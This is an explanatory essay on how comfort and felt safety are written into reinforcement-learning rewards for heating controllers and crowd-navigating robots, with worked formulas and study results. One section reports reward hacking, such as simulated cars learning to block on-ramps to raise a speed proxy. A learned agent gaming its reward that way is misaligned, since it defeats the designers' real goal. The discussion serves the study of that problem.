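# Human comfort and perceived safety in the reward functions of learned agents

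## How comfort and felt safety enter a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, acts in some setting (a heating system, a car, a conversation), receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that determines these numbers, and a designer has to write it or train it. Comfort and the sense of being safe have no natural unit, so a designer who wants an agent to respect them must find a quantity that a computer can calculate at every step and include it in the reward. Engineers have done this for room temperature, robots in crowds, self-driving cars and chatbots, but some have taken much more care than others over whether the quantity tracks what people feel.

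### Reward, return and policy

A delivery robot might have to cross a waiting room where one person sits. Its reward function could give −1 for each step on the way and +10 for the step that reaches the door. A three-step crossing would then earn −1, −1 and +10, and the sum, 8, is the return of that episode. The policy is the learned rule by which the robot picks its actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it more strictly, as a function that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. Many formulations, including the one in that paper, also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the return of the same crossing is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

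Now suppose there are two routes, both three steps long. One passes 30 centimetres from the person's knees and the other passes a metre and a half away. Both routes have a return of 8. The reward function has no term for the person, so training favours neither route, and in that technical sense the agent is indifferent between them.

Indifference to a person's comfort rarely stays harmless. If extra battery use lowers the wider route's return by 0.1, the returns become 8 and 7.9, and the best policy brushes past the person every time, however much the person minds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that an objective covering one aspect of a setting may be implicitly indifferent to the others, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formalises this for a world of limited resources where a person values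 several attributes and the reward covers only some of them. Under the conditions of its main theorem, optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off.

A reward term for a person's comfort changes the robot's behaviour only if its weight is large enough. A penalty of 2 for a step closer than one metre to the person lowers the near route's return from 8 to 6, below the wide route's 7.9, so the robot takes the wide route. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it only to 7.95, so the robot passes as close as before, even though the reward function includes comfort.

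### Physical safety, perceived safety and comfort

Physical safety is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels. Comfort is how at ease a person is with their surroundings or with what the agent does.

A taxi passenger can have any two of comfort, felt safety and actual safety without the third. If the driver looks at his phone while driving smoothly at 150 km/h on an empty motorway at night, the passenger may doze comfortably and feel safe, but she is in real danger. If he drives through town at 10 km/h and brakes jerkily, she is at little risk and knows it, but she may feel sick. If he drives smoothly across a high bridge in a sound car, she may be safe and physically comfortable but frightened by the drop.

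Robotics researchers have mostly worked on physical safety. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, call it necessary but not sufficient, because someone working beside a fast arm with a sharp tool would be under constant stress even if the system could prevent every injury. Researchers disagree about how perceived safety relates to comfort. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who wrote the widely used Godspeed questionnaires on how people see robots, include the user's level of comfort in their definition of perceived safety. Akalin and colleagues treat comfort as one of six factors that influence perceived safety, and note that other researchers use the words as synonyms. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), whose survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* covers 114 papers, count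 comfort only when the discomfort is related to possible harm, which would exclude the nausea in the taxi.

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021) had 27 young adults play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and rate both comfort and perceived safety after each of five conditions. The two ratings correlated at 0.78, partly because one of the eight items in the safety scale runs from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable". They diverged somewhat in the condition where the robot belittled people's answers. Mean comfort fell significantly, from 5.0 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while perceived safety fell from 3.7 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, which was not significant. With 27 people, that doesn't prove that perceived safety held steady, but it is a reason not to substitute one rating for the other.

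### Measuring what people feel

Questionnaires are the most common instrument, probably because they are cheap. On a typical Godspeed item, people mark a point from 1 to 5 between "anxious" and "relaxed". *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of four-legged robots, averaged eight items of this kind into one perceived-safety score per person. People fill in the questionnaire after the event, so one frightening second and a calm minute end up in the same score. This is a drawback for reinforcement learning, because a reward function has to produce a number at every step. To get a record over time, some researchers give people a device. In some studies of automated vehicles, for example, pedestrians held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross.

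Heart rate, breathing, the skin's sweat response, and the activity of the muscle that furrows the brow also provide continuous signals. People cannot easily fake these signals, but they are hard to interpret. Rubagotti and colleagues describe how Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft tried to infer people's feelings near a moving robot arm. Their first method measured how strongly people reacted but could not reliably distinguish good feelings from bad ones, because the brow muscle's activity, which is informative when people look at pictures, was irrelevant when the stimulus was a robot. Models fitted to each user later did better.

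In the Pepper experiment, Akalin and colleagues used two classifiers to sort moments into higher and lower perceived safety from wristband data. The better classifier was right 79% of the time, though I am wary of that figure.

The analysis excluded 11 of the 27 participants because their signals were poor. Each data point summarised a 60-second window that overlapped heavily with neighbouring windows, so the test data may have closely resembled the training data.

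People's behaviour is another source, especially the distance they keep from a robot. It may not match the questionnaires. Linard warns in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction* that people who say they trust a system completely may not act that way.

### Three ways of encoding comfort

The oldest way is a hand-written term. The designer picks a physical quantity and subtracts a penalty from the task reward:

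reward = task reward − w × max(0, d₀ − d)

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ the distance below which the penalty starts, and w its weight. For a car the penalty might be the square of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and for a heating system the number of degrees outside a set band. Such terms are easy to interpret, but the designer still has to choose their constants. In an experiment described in the Rubagotti survey, Tamio Arai and colleagues concluded from questionnaires and skin response that an industrial arm should stay two metres from people and move no faster than 0.5 m/s. Those numbers may not suit a robot vacuum cleaner, and Linard notes that preferred distances vary with the type of robot and its task.

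A designer can instead fit a model to people's ratings. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, start from an index between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). For an approaching robot it is

index = [(d − v²/2a − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

where v is the speed of approach, a the robot's maximum braking, and 0.46 and 3.7 metres are the outer limits of what proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, calls intimate and social space. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 go to the nearer end. The exponent ρ stands for the person. Take a robot two metres away, approaching at 0.5 m/s, that can brake at 1 m/s². With ρ = 1 the index is 0.44. For a warier person with ρ = 2 it is 0.19, and for a relaxed one with ρ = 0.5 it is 0.66.

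Pandey and colleagues had 61 people either watch a rescue robot or ride on it, then used least squares to choose the ρ that brought the index closest to the participants' safety ratings. They fitted the index afterwards and did not use it to control the robot. To use it for training, a designer would add it to the reward at each step. The ratings can change only ρ, so the index can't account for anything beyond distance and speed, such as noise or an approach from behind.

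The remaining way asks people to choose instead of rate. Shown two drives, or two replies from a chatbot, a person says which they prefer, and a model learns to give every item a score that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

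If drive A scores 2.0 and drive B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The resulting preference model's score can serve as the reward. In language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula uses only the difference between the two drives' scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 69%. A preference model fitted this way can therefore rank two drives without showing whether either is tolerable. A designer who needs a minimum level of comfort has to get it from ratings or from some other question.

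### Testing a proxy against people

Each of these quantities is an easily computed proxy for what people feel. Validating a proxy means checking it against human judgement on cases not used to fit it.

Suppose a robot passes people at closest distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 metres, and their mean comfort ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 5.5. The 4-metre pass was rated slightly lower than the 2-metre pass, perhaps because the robot seemed to be avoiding them. Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates distance to comfort, is 0.70. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank orders, is 0.90. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that distance and comfort rank in the same order. Here that is nine of the ten possible pairs, or 90%, where random guessing would average 50%. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure for driving rewards, builds on the same kind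 of count.) For training, order usually matters more than a straight-line fit, but the size of the differences matters too, because an agent trades comfort against time and energy.

A proxy's accuracy or correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without a figure for rater agreement, because disagreement among people limits how well any proxy can do. Suppose that for every pair of drives, 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people picked at random then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The best possible proxy always sides with the majority and matches a random individual 80% of the time. An accuracy of 75% would be close to the maximum here, but mediocre in a task where nearly everyone agrees. Similarly, if two independent rounds of ratings correlate at 0.64, a proxy can be expected to correlate with a single round at no more than 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

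Averaging over many raters lets a proxy predict ratings more accurately, but it can hide real differences between people. In another experiment from the Rubagotti survey, Dorothea Koert and colleagues tested a method that adjusts a robot arm's timing to the person beside it. One group of participants found it safe and another found it unsafe. A proxy that perfectly predicts the average rating across both groups may not match how safe any participant felt.

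### Why a good proxy can fail after training

A proxy can pass all of these tests and still lead the agent to behave badly. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the result is reward hacking, where the agent raises its reward in a way that does not serve the goal the reward was meant to represent.

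Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human-like driving. When trained on speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway ran freely while the cars on the ramp stood still. True reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. A policy trained directly on commute time reached −930.

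The correlation was real, but it came from data in which drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good. Optimisation pushes an agent towards whatever scores highest, and the highest scores often lie in situations missing from the sample used to check the proxy. The waiting-room robot would fail in the same way. More distance did mean more comfort between half a metre and two metres, but if the reward keeps rising with distance, the robot may stay in the corridor until everyone has left.

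Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Across all possible policies, almost no proxy qualifies, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward or the true reward on a different scale. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that training not leave things worse than the base policy, and they achieve this by penalising departures from that policy. In their theory, the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. This factor is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.71 at r = 0.7, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty.

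The penalty in RLHF usually compares the actions that the two policies would take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the situations the policies end up in, because small changes in action add up. A robot that moves five centimetres closer to a person at every step does nothing unusual at any one moment, but it ends up far too close. In the traffic simulator, their penalty brought true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy. That result is for the best penalty strength they tried, and picking it required the true reward, which a simulator can supply. For comfort, picking the best strength requires putting the trained agent in front of people and asking them again.

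## Thermal comfort as a reward for heating and cooling controllers

The simplest way to reward comfort is to choose a temperature band and subtract a point whenever the person is outside it. Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, did this for the heating and air conditioning of a car. Their agent chooses the temperature and flow of the air from the vents and how much of it recirculates. At each step it receives

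reward = c − E/w

where c is 0 if the occupant's equivalent temperature is 24 ± 1 °C and −1 otherwise, E is the heating or cooling power in watts plus a small charge for air flow, and w is 30,000.

Equivalent temperature combines air temperature, radiant heat from surrounding surfaces and air movement. In nearly still air, it is the average of the air and radiant temperatures. If the air is at 22 °C but the sun has heated the seats and dashboard to 30 °C, the equivalent temperature is 26 °C and the agent loses a point. In faster air, the formula also accounts for clothing, which Brusey and colleagues fixed at long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt.

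The divisor w sets the weight of energy use relative to comfort. At w = 30,000, a step outside the band lowers the reward by 1, as much as drawing 30,000 watts for that step. Over a whole drive, one extra percentage point of time in comfort therefore offsets 300 watts of average power. A policy that keeps the passenger comfortable 60% of the time on 700 watts earns the same average reward, −0.423 per step, as one that manages 61% on 1,000 watts. At w = 1,000, the lowest value Brusey and colleagues tried, the same percentage point offsets only 10 watts, and the agent will often earn more reward by leaving the passenger cold. As they raised w, comfort and energy use mostly rose together. They did not ask passengers which balance of the two they would choose.

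In simulations across 200 starting conditions, the trained agent kept the passenger in the comfort band 67% of the time using 0.77 kW, compared with 55% and 0.88 kW for the best hand-coded controller. (The paper's average rewards don't match its printed formula, so the comfort and power figures are the safer comparison.) A controller built to a commercial specification kept the passenger in the band only 5% to 7% of the time. Some of the simulated cabins started at close to 50 °C, but every controller was tested from the same starting conditions. Either the commercial design leaves people uncomfortable almost all the time, or the simulation or the band leaves out something that matters to them. Brusey and colleagues suggest that the commercial controller's designers may have limited the fan speed to reduce noise, which this reward does not include.

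The band is also crude about temperature itself. The agent loses the same point at 25.1 °C as at 45 °C.

### Fanger's predicted mean vote

The usual alternative in buildings is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970. Its six inputs are air temperature, mean radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, and the person's metabolic rate and clothing insulation. It estimates the average vote of a group of people on a seven-point scale: −3 (cold), −2 (cool), −1 (slightly cool), 0 (neutral), 1 (slightly warm), 2 (warm) and 3 (hot). Fanger based the model on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of college age (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*).

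The model works from a heat balance. Let M be a person's metabolic rate, in watts per square metre of skin. Let L be the heat their body produces minus the heat it would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. In the international standard ISO 7730,

PMV = (0.303 e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

For desk work M is about 70, which makes the bracketed term 0.052. A surplus of 10 watts per square metre then gives a PMV of about 0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly warm.

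Fanger also estimated how many people would be dissatisfied at a given mean vote, counting everyone who votes 2 or 3 on either side of neutral. This is the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 e^(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At a PMV of 0.5 the exponent is −0.0566, so PPD is 100 − 95 × 0.945, or about 10%. By this formula, PPD is lowest at neutral, where 5% of occupants are still dissatisfied, and rises to 26% at ±1 and 77% at ±2.

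Either number can go straight into a reward. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, note that reinforcement learning studies from 2020 to 2025 still optimised PMV, votes on the same kind of scale, or simplified reward functions. A minimal version is

reward = −PPD/100 − P/w

where P is power in watts. With w = 5,000, one percentage point of PPD is worth 50 watts. Suppose that on a winter day it takes an extra 500 watts to raise a room from a PMV of −1 to −0.5, and another 500 to reach 0. The first step lowers PPD by 16 points, which is worth about 800 watts, so the agent takes it. The second lowers PPD by only 5 points, worth about 260 watts, so the agent stops at −0.5. Unlike the cabin agent, this one gets credit for every improvement, and it has a sensible reason to stop short of perfection. All of this depends on PPD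 falling in a real room as it does in the formula.

### PMV against occupants' votes

Cheung and colleagues tested PMV on the Global Thermal Comfort Database II from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. The database holds about 107,000 records from more than 50 field studies. For 56,771 records, they had both a person's own vote and a PMV for the conditions at the time. They rounded both to the seven-point scale, and PMV matched the vote 34% of the time. The average error was about one point on the scale, and PMV explained 8% of the variance in votes.

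Of these votes, 41% were neutral, so always guessing "neutral" would have beaten the model. Random guessing among the seven answers is too easy a benchmark, since it would be right only 14% of the time. Cheung and colleagues also built a predictor from air temperature alone and fitted its cut-offs to the database. It was right 43% of the time, and it predicted "neutral" for everything from 18 to 30 °C.

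PMV was most accurate when it predicted neutral, but it was right only 43% of the time. It was right 11% of the time when it predicted cool and 7% when it predicted cold. More than half of the people in those two predicted categories voted neutral or warmer. Accuracy was similar in air-conditioned (35%) and naturally ventilated buildings (34%), but it fell to 25% in homes, possibly because people at home can more easily change their clothes or open a window.

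*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, a Chinese test using 41,977 records, found a similar accuracy of 41.2% in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

The comparison with PPD matters more for a reward function, because it concerns whether people object to the conditions. Where PMV predicted neutral, PPD would be about 5%, but roughly a quarter of the votes in the database were "unacceptable". Where PMV predicted cool or cold, PPD would be 77% or 99%, but the share of "unacceptable" votes was still roughly a quarter. On the warm side the share rose, to around 30% at predicted warm and two-thirds at predicted hot. These votes come from different people in different buildings, so they don't show what would happen if someone turned down the heating in one office. But an agent trained on PPD would act as if moving from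 predicted cold to neutral removed nearly all the dissatisfaction, and the field data give little support for that.

### The group-average defence

Defenders of PMV can object that Fanger designed it to predict a mean. *Development of an adaptation table to enhance the accuracy* (Li, Rezgui and colleagues, 2020) describes an implicit assumption that PMV can predict the thermal sensation of a large population. People in the same room disagree, so even a perfect forecast of their average would miss many individual votes. To that extent, the 34% figure is an unfair measure of the model.

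Cheung and colleagues therefore also averaged the votes. They grouped all votes with the same rounded PMV and fitted a line:

mean vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

If PMV predicted group averages correctly, the slope would be 1 and the constant 0. Differences between individuals can't explain the shortfall, since they should largely average out. At a PMV of −2 (cool), the line gives a mean vote of −0.66, which is between neutral (0) and slightly cool (−1).

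This evidence is not decisive. Each group pooled people from many buildings, whereas the defence is about people who share a room. Researchers also had to estimate clothing and activity, and random errors in these estimates would flatten the line even if Fanger's equation were correct. Cheung and colleagues cannot tell how much of the inaccuracy comes from the model and how much from its inputs. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, because a controller in an ordinary building also has to rely on estimates, which will probably be worse than those of trained researchers.

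The defence holds up in some places. In classrooms in temperate climates with both air conditioning and natural ventilation, the slope was 0.84, while in homes it was 0.35. Cheung and colleagues suggest that classrooms may have done better than offices and homes because pupils, much like Fanger's subjects in their chamber, have little control over the room, and because they are closer to those subjects in age.

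PPD was more accurate when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from people's actual votes on how warm they felt instead of from PMV. Between slightly cool and slightly warm, it came within 8 percentage points of the share of people who called conditions unacceptable. Most of the error therefore seems to come from predicting how warm people feel.

In the winter example, the fitted line gives a mean vote of −0.25 at a PMV of −1 and −0.05 at a PMV of −0.5, and both round to neutral. The agent uses 500 watts to make a difference that the group may hardly notice.

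### Overrides and personal comfort models

If PMV is poor at predicting what people feel, a controller can learn from the occupants instead. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on overrides, when someone switches the air conditioner on or off against the agent's choice. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) The penalty for an override depends on how many others came in the previous four hours, with recent ones counting most. An override 15 minutes after another adds a penalty of about 1.65, before the weighting against energy. As the formula stands, an isolated override adds no penalty, so the agent learns to avoid repeated complaints more than single ones.

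The agent also earns a small bonus whenever someone is at home and leaves the controls alone. This assumes that people who don't adjust the controls are comfortable, which is doubtful, since Liang and colleagues cite a finding that only 19.4% of occupants actively used their programmable thermostats.

A formula, rather than real occupants, generated the overrides during training. Whenever the agent made the wrong choice with someone at home, the chance of an override in that quarter of an hour was ((T − 22)/3)², up to a cap, where T is the indoor temperature in °C. At 23.5 °C that is 25%. The only comfort preference the agent could learn was therefore for 22 °C, which a designer could have written into the reward directly. The study shows that an agent can learn from overrides if people behave like the formula.

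Ihianle and colleagues used personal comfort models, which predict one person's responses instead of a group's average. Fourteen people wore sensors during everyday activities and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. For each person, the researchers trained a model on heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature close to the body, and the weather. The main term in the controller's reward is the model's probability that the person wants no change. The reward subtracts penalties for large adjustments, frequent switching and energy use.

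With the best set of inputs, the models predicted the right answer 71.5% of the time on average. This isn't comparable with PMV's 34%, because the models had three possible answers and PMV had seven. It also overstates how well the models predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.15 for ten of the 14 people. One person's model had an accuracy of 89% but a kappa of exactly 0, which a model would get by always giving the same answer. If its probabilities barely change either, the agent learns almost nothing about which temperature that person prefers, and the penalties for acting favour doing nothing.

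Nobody experienced the trained controllers' choices. The dataset had no indoor temperatures or thermostat readings, so the agent's actions changed a simulated quantity, and Ihianle and colleagues measured the resulting comfort with the same personal models that had supplied the reward. A high comfort score therefore means that the agent has learned to choose actions that the models rate as comfortable. Only a trial with the 14 people could show whether they agree.

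Researchers have also used language models to simulate occupants, but the same difficulty remains. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) concludes that such work still depends on uncalibrated assumptions about how well the simulated occupants reflect real people's preferences.

### A trained controller in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller on real occupants in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. The controller ran the heat pump of a house in Indiana for a month in the winter of 2025. They knew of earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaling 43 days.

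Mulayim and colleagues measure discomfort by the distance from the occupants' chosen temperatures rather than by PMV. Those temperatures were 18 °C from midnight to six and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The reward subtracts $0.15 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, a charge for peak demand, and $3 for every degree-hour away from the chosen temperature. They tuned the $3 by hand in simulation. By their estimate of how energy use varies with the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature, keeping the house one degree cooler saves about 0.2 kWh an hour, or 3 cents, so the penalty for a degree of discomfort is about 100 times the saving on electricity.

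Even so, on a typical cold day the controller kept the house one to two degrees below the chosen temperature. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to the weight on comfort, but a penalty about a hundred times the saving should have prevented it. A likelier explanation is that the reward affected the controller's decisions only indirectly, which can leave a house too cold even when the comfort penalty is large. The controller planned each hour using internal weights it had first learned by imitating the existing system. After the first day, the reward adjusted those weights only once every 24 hours, and most were still changing when the month ended.

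Mulayim and colleagues calculated PPD afterwards, using fixed assumptions about clothing and activity. It averaged 13.5% under the learned controller, 7.3% under ordinary thermostat control, and 9.9% under a conventional predictive controller that they had tuned to keep PPD below 10%.

The occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the month the learned controller ran. The first report came on the second day, after the indoor temperature had dropped. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when the thermostat setting and the measured room temperature were both 18 °C. The occupants had asked for 18 °C at that hour, so the discomfort term in the reward was zero.

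## Personal-space penalties for robots that move through crowds

For robots that move among people, distance is the usual proxy for human comfort. The American anthropologist Edward Hall founded proxemics, the study of interpersonal distance. In *The Hidden Dimension*, Hall (1966) divided the space around a person into four zones. Intimate distance, at which people embrace or whisper, extends to 0.46 metres (18 inches). Personal distance, for conversation between friends, extends from there to 1.2 metres, and social distance, for impersonal business, extends to 3.7 metres. Public distance, which a speaker keeps from an audience, is anything beyond that.

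Hall compiled these figures from observations and interviews, mainly with healthy middle-class adults from the northeastern United States, many of them in business or the professions. He cautioned that they did not represent people in general, or even Americans in general. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior*, Hall (1963) recalls that he was drawn to the subject after noticing that people from different cultures attached different meanings to the same measured distance. The zones also describe people who are interacting with one another, whereas strangers in a corridor often pass within a metre without either minding. Hall's observations did not include people passing robots.

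### The 20-centimetre penalty

Much of the reinforcement learning work on crowds descends from CADRL, a method for steering simulated discs to their goals without collisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it at MIT. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, a different team in Lausanne, used nearly the same reward in CrowdNav, a simulator that later researchers have kept using. Let d be the smallest gap, in metres, between the edge of the robot and the edge of the nearest person during one time step. The CrowdNav reward is

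| What happens in the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision (d below 0) | −0.25 |
| Gap under 20 cm (d from 0 to 0.2) | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

A step with a gap of 10 centimetres incurs a penalty of 0.05. For a robot whose preferred speed is 1 m/s, the discount factor works out at 0.9 per second. Reaching the goal is then worth 0.349 after 10 seconds and 0.314 after 11, so a second's delay reduces the reward by 0.035. One step at 10 centimetres, five seconds into the trip, reduces it by 0.05 × 0.59, or 0.030. The robot will therefore pass this close to someone for a single step if doing so saves it a second.

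Above 20 centimetres the penalty is zero, so the robot gains nothing by passing at two metres instead of 21 centimetres. The MIT team intended this. When an early version of their agent kept more than 0.4 metres from another agent, the team called this distance "too much slack".

There is little evidence for the 0.2-metre threshold. Chen and colleagues at MIT introduced it for collision avoidance and cited no study of people where they defined it. Chen and colleagues in Lausanne used it to penalise "uncomfortable distances", again without evidence, and called the share of time below 0.2 metres the "discomfort frequency". Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, report the same quantity as a "rate of discomfort" and describe it as rooted in proxemics. But 0.2 metres is less than half the radius of Hall's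 intimate zone, so a robot that follows a stranger at 25 centimetres counts as causing no discomfort.

The formula has also changed from paper to paper. In the 2016 version the middle line reads −0.1 − d/2, so the penalty grows from 0.1 at contact to 0.2 at the edge of the zone, and an agent that is too close does better by moving closer. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty for getting too close, but *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) repeats it. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) uses −0.1 + 0.05d, so the penalty barely changes between contact and 0.2 metres, then drops to zero. *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raises the collision penalty to 1 and ends the penalty for closeness at 0.1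 metres. These changes are easier to understand if nobody regarded the numbers as measurements of comfort.

### A reward with four zones

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, replace the threshold with a smooth field around each person. At distance r from the person's position, the field is a sum of four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones:

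φ(r) = sum over the zones of A × e^(−(r − μ)²/2σ²)

| Zone | Centre μ (m) | Spread σ (m) | Weight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

At 0.45 metres, the four curves contribute 0.040, 0.300, 0.082 and 0.003, giving a field value of 0.42. The field is 0.62 at the person's own position, 0.17 at 1.2 metres and 0.05 at 2.6 metres. Unlike the CrowdNav penalty, its value differs between one metre and two.

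The centres match Hall's zones only loosely. The "social" curve peaks at 1 metre, which is inside Hall's personal zone, and the "public" curve peaks at 2.6 metres, inside his social zone. Soualhi and colleagues chose weights that fall with distance and did not fit them to anyone's judgements.

To turn the field into a reward, they add up the fields of all the people the robot can detect and map the sum s to the range 0 to 1 with 1 − e^(−s). The cost C is a weighted average of the result over a disc with a five-metre radius around the robot. The weights follow another bell curve, centred on the robot, with a standard deviation of 3.3 metres.

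That curve is very wide and blurs most of the detail in the field. With the published settings, C for a single person is about 0.059 when the robot's centre is half a metre from the person's, and only 3% lower at one metre. (The paper doesn't report these values; they follow from its formulas.) C therefore depends much more on how many people are within a few metres than on how close the nearest one is.

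At each step before the last, the robot receives the distance in metres by which it has approached its goal, plus

comfort term = −λ(C_t − C_(t−1)), with λ = 15

The robot gains reward when C falls and loses reward when C rises. Backing away from a lone person, from half a metre to one metre, earns about 0.03, the same as three centimetres of progress. On the last step, the only reward is +10 for reaching the goal or −10 for a collision.

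### What the comfort term adds up to

Because the term rewards changes in C and not its level, most of it cancels over an episode. The paper does not work this out, but it follows from the formula. If n is the last step before the final one, and there is no discounting, then

total = −λ[(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_n − C_(n−1))] = −λ(C_n − C₀)

Every cost in between is added once and subtracted once, so these costs cancel. A robot that brushes past ten people therefore gets the same total as one that goes around them, provided that both have the same C at the start and the same C at the end.

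Soualhi and colleagues train with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so the cancellation is not quite complete. Collecting the terms for each C gives

discounted total = λC₀ − λγ^(n−1)C_n − λ(1 − γ)[C₁ + γC₂ + … + γ^(n−2)C_(n−1)]

Each intermediate step now has a penalty of λ(1 − γ)C, which is also discounted. With λ = 15 and γ = 0.99, the penalty before discounting is 0.15C, a hundredth of a direct penalty of 15C.

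Suppose C rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the robot cuts through a group for ten steps, then returns to 0.1. The robot receives a penalty of 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 when it enters the group and a reward of 4.5 when it leaves ten steps later. Discounting reduces that reward to 4.07, so the net penalty for the intrusion is 0.43.

That still has an effect, because the pressure to hurry also comes only from discounting. A robot ten metres and forty steps from its goal loses about 0.15 for each step of delay, and it would accept a delay of up to three steps to avoid the group. Comfort is still a goal, but its effective weight is 0.15 rather than 15, and that weight depends on the discount factor, which designers normally choose for other reasons. At γ = 0.999 the weight would be 0.015. If the formula had used γC_t in place of C_t, the intermediate penalties would have vanished.

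The end of the trip matters far more. The last C before arrival keeps nearly its full weight of 15, apart from the discount, and no later step cancels it. A robot that is one step from its goal in a crowd, with C at 0.4, gets 10 if it goes in. If it waits ten steps for people to disperse and C falls to 0.1, it gets 4.5 more, for a total of about 13 after discounting. A robot following the policy with the highest return might therefore hurry through the crowd and then wait near its destination until people have left.

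Soualhi and colleagues present the term as reward shaping, meaning extra reward that guides learning without defining what the designer wants. They argue that it therefore does not encourage the robot to stall where C is high. Shaping is a sensible way to avoid a known problem, since a direct penalty of 15C would reduce the reward for crossing a crowd so much that the robot might never set out. The researchers also suggest that the reward aligns the learning objective with comfortable minimum distances, but the sum above gives little support for that.

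In simulation, the comfort term kept the robot farther from people. When a robot using a network called AttnGraph moved among 15 simulated people crossing a circle, its closest approach to anyone averaged 0.65 metres, compared with 0.48 without the term. It spent 6.6% of the time within 0.45 metres of someone, down from 11.1%. It reached its goal in 87% of episodes, up from 83%, but its path was 0.8 metres longer. In a corridor, the average closest approach rose from 0.16 to 0.67 metres. Across the two networks and two settings, the robot took 0.5 to 2.1 seconds longer to arrive, so any waiting near the goal must have been brief.

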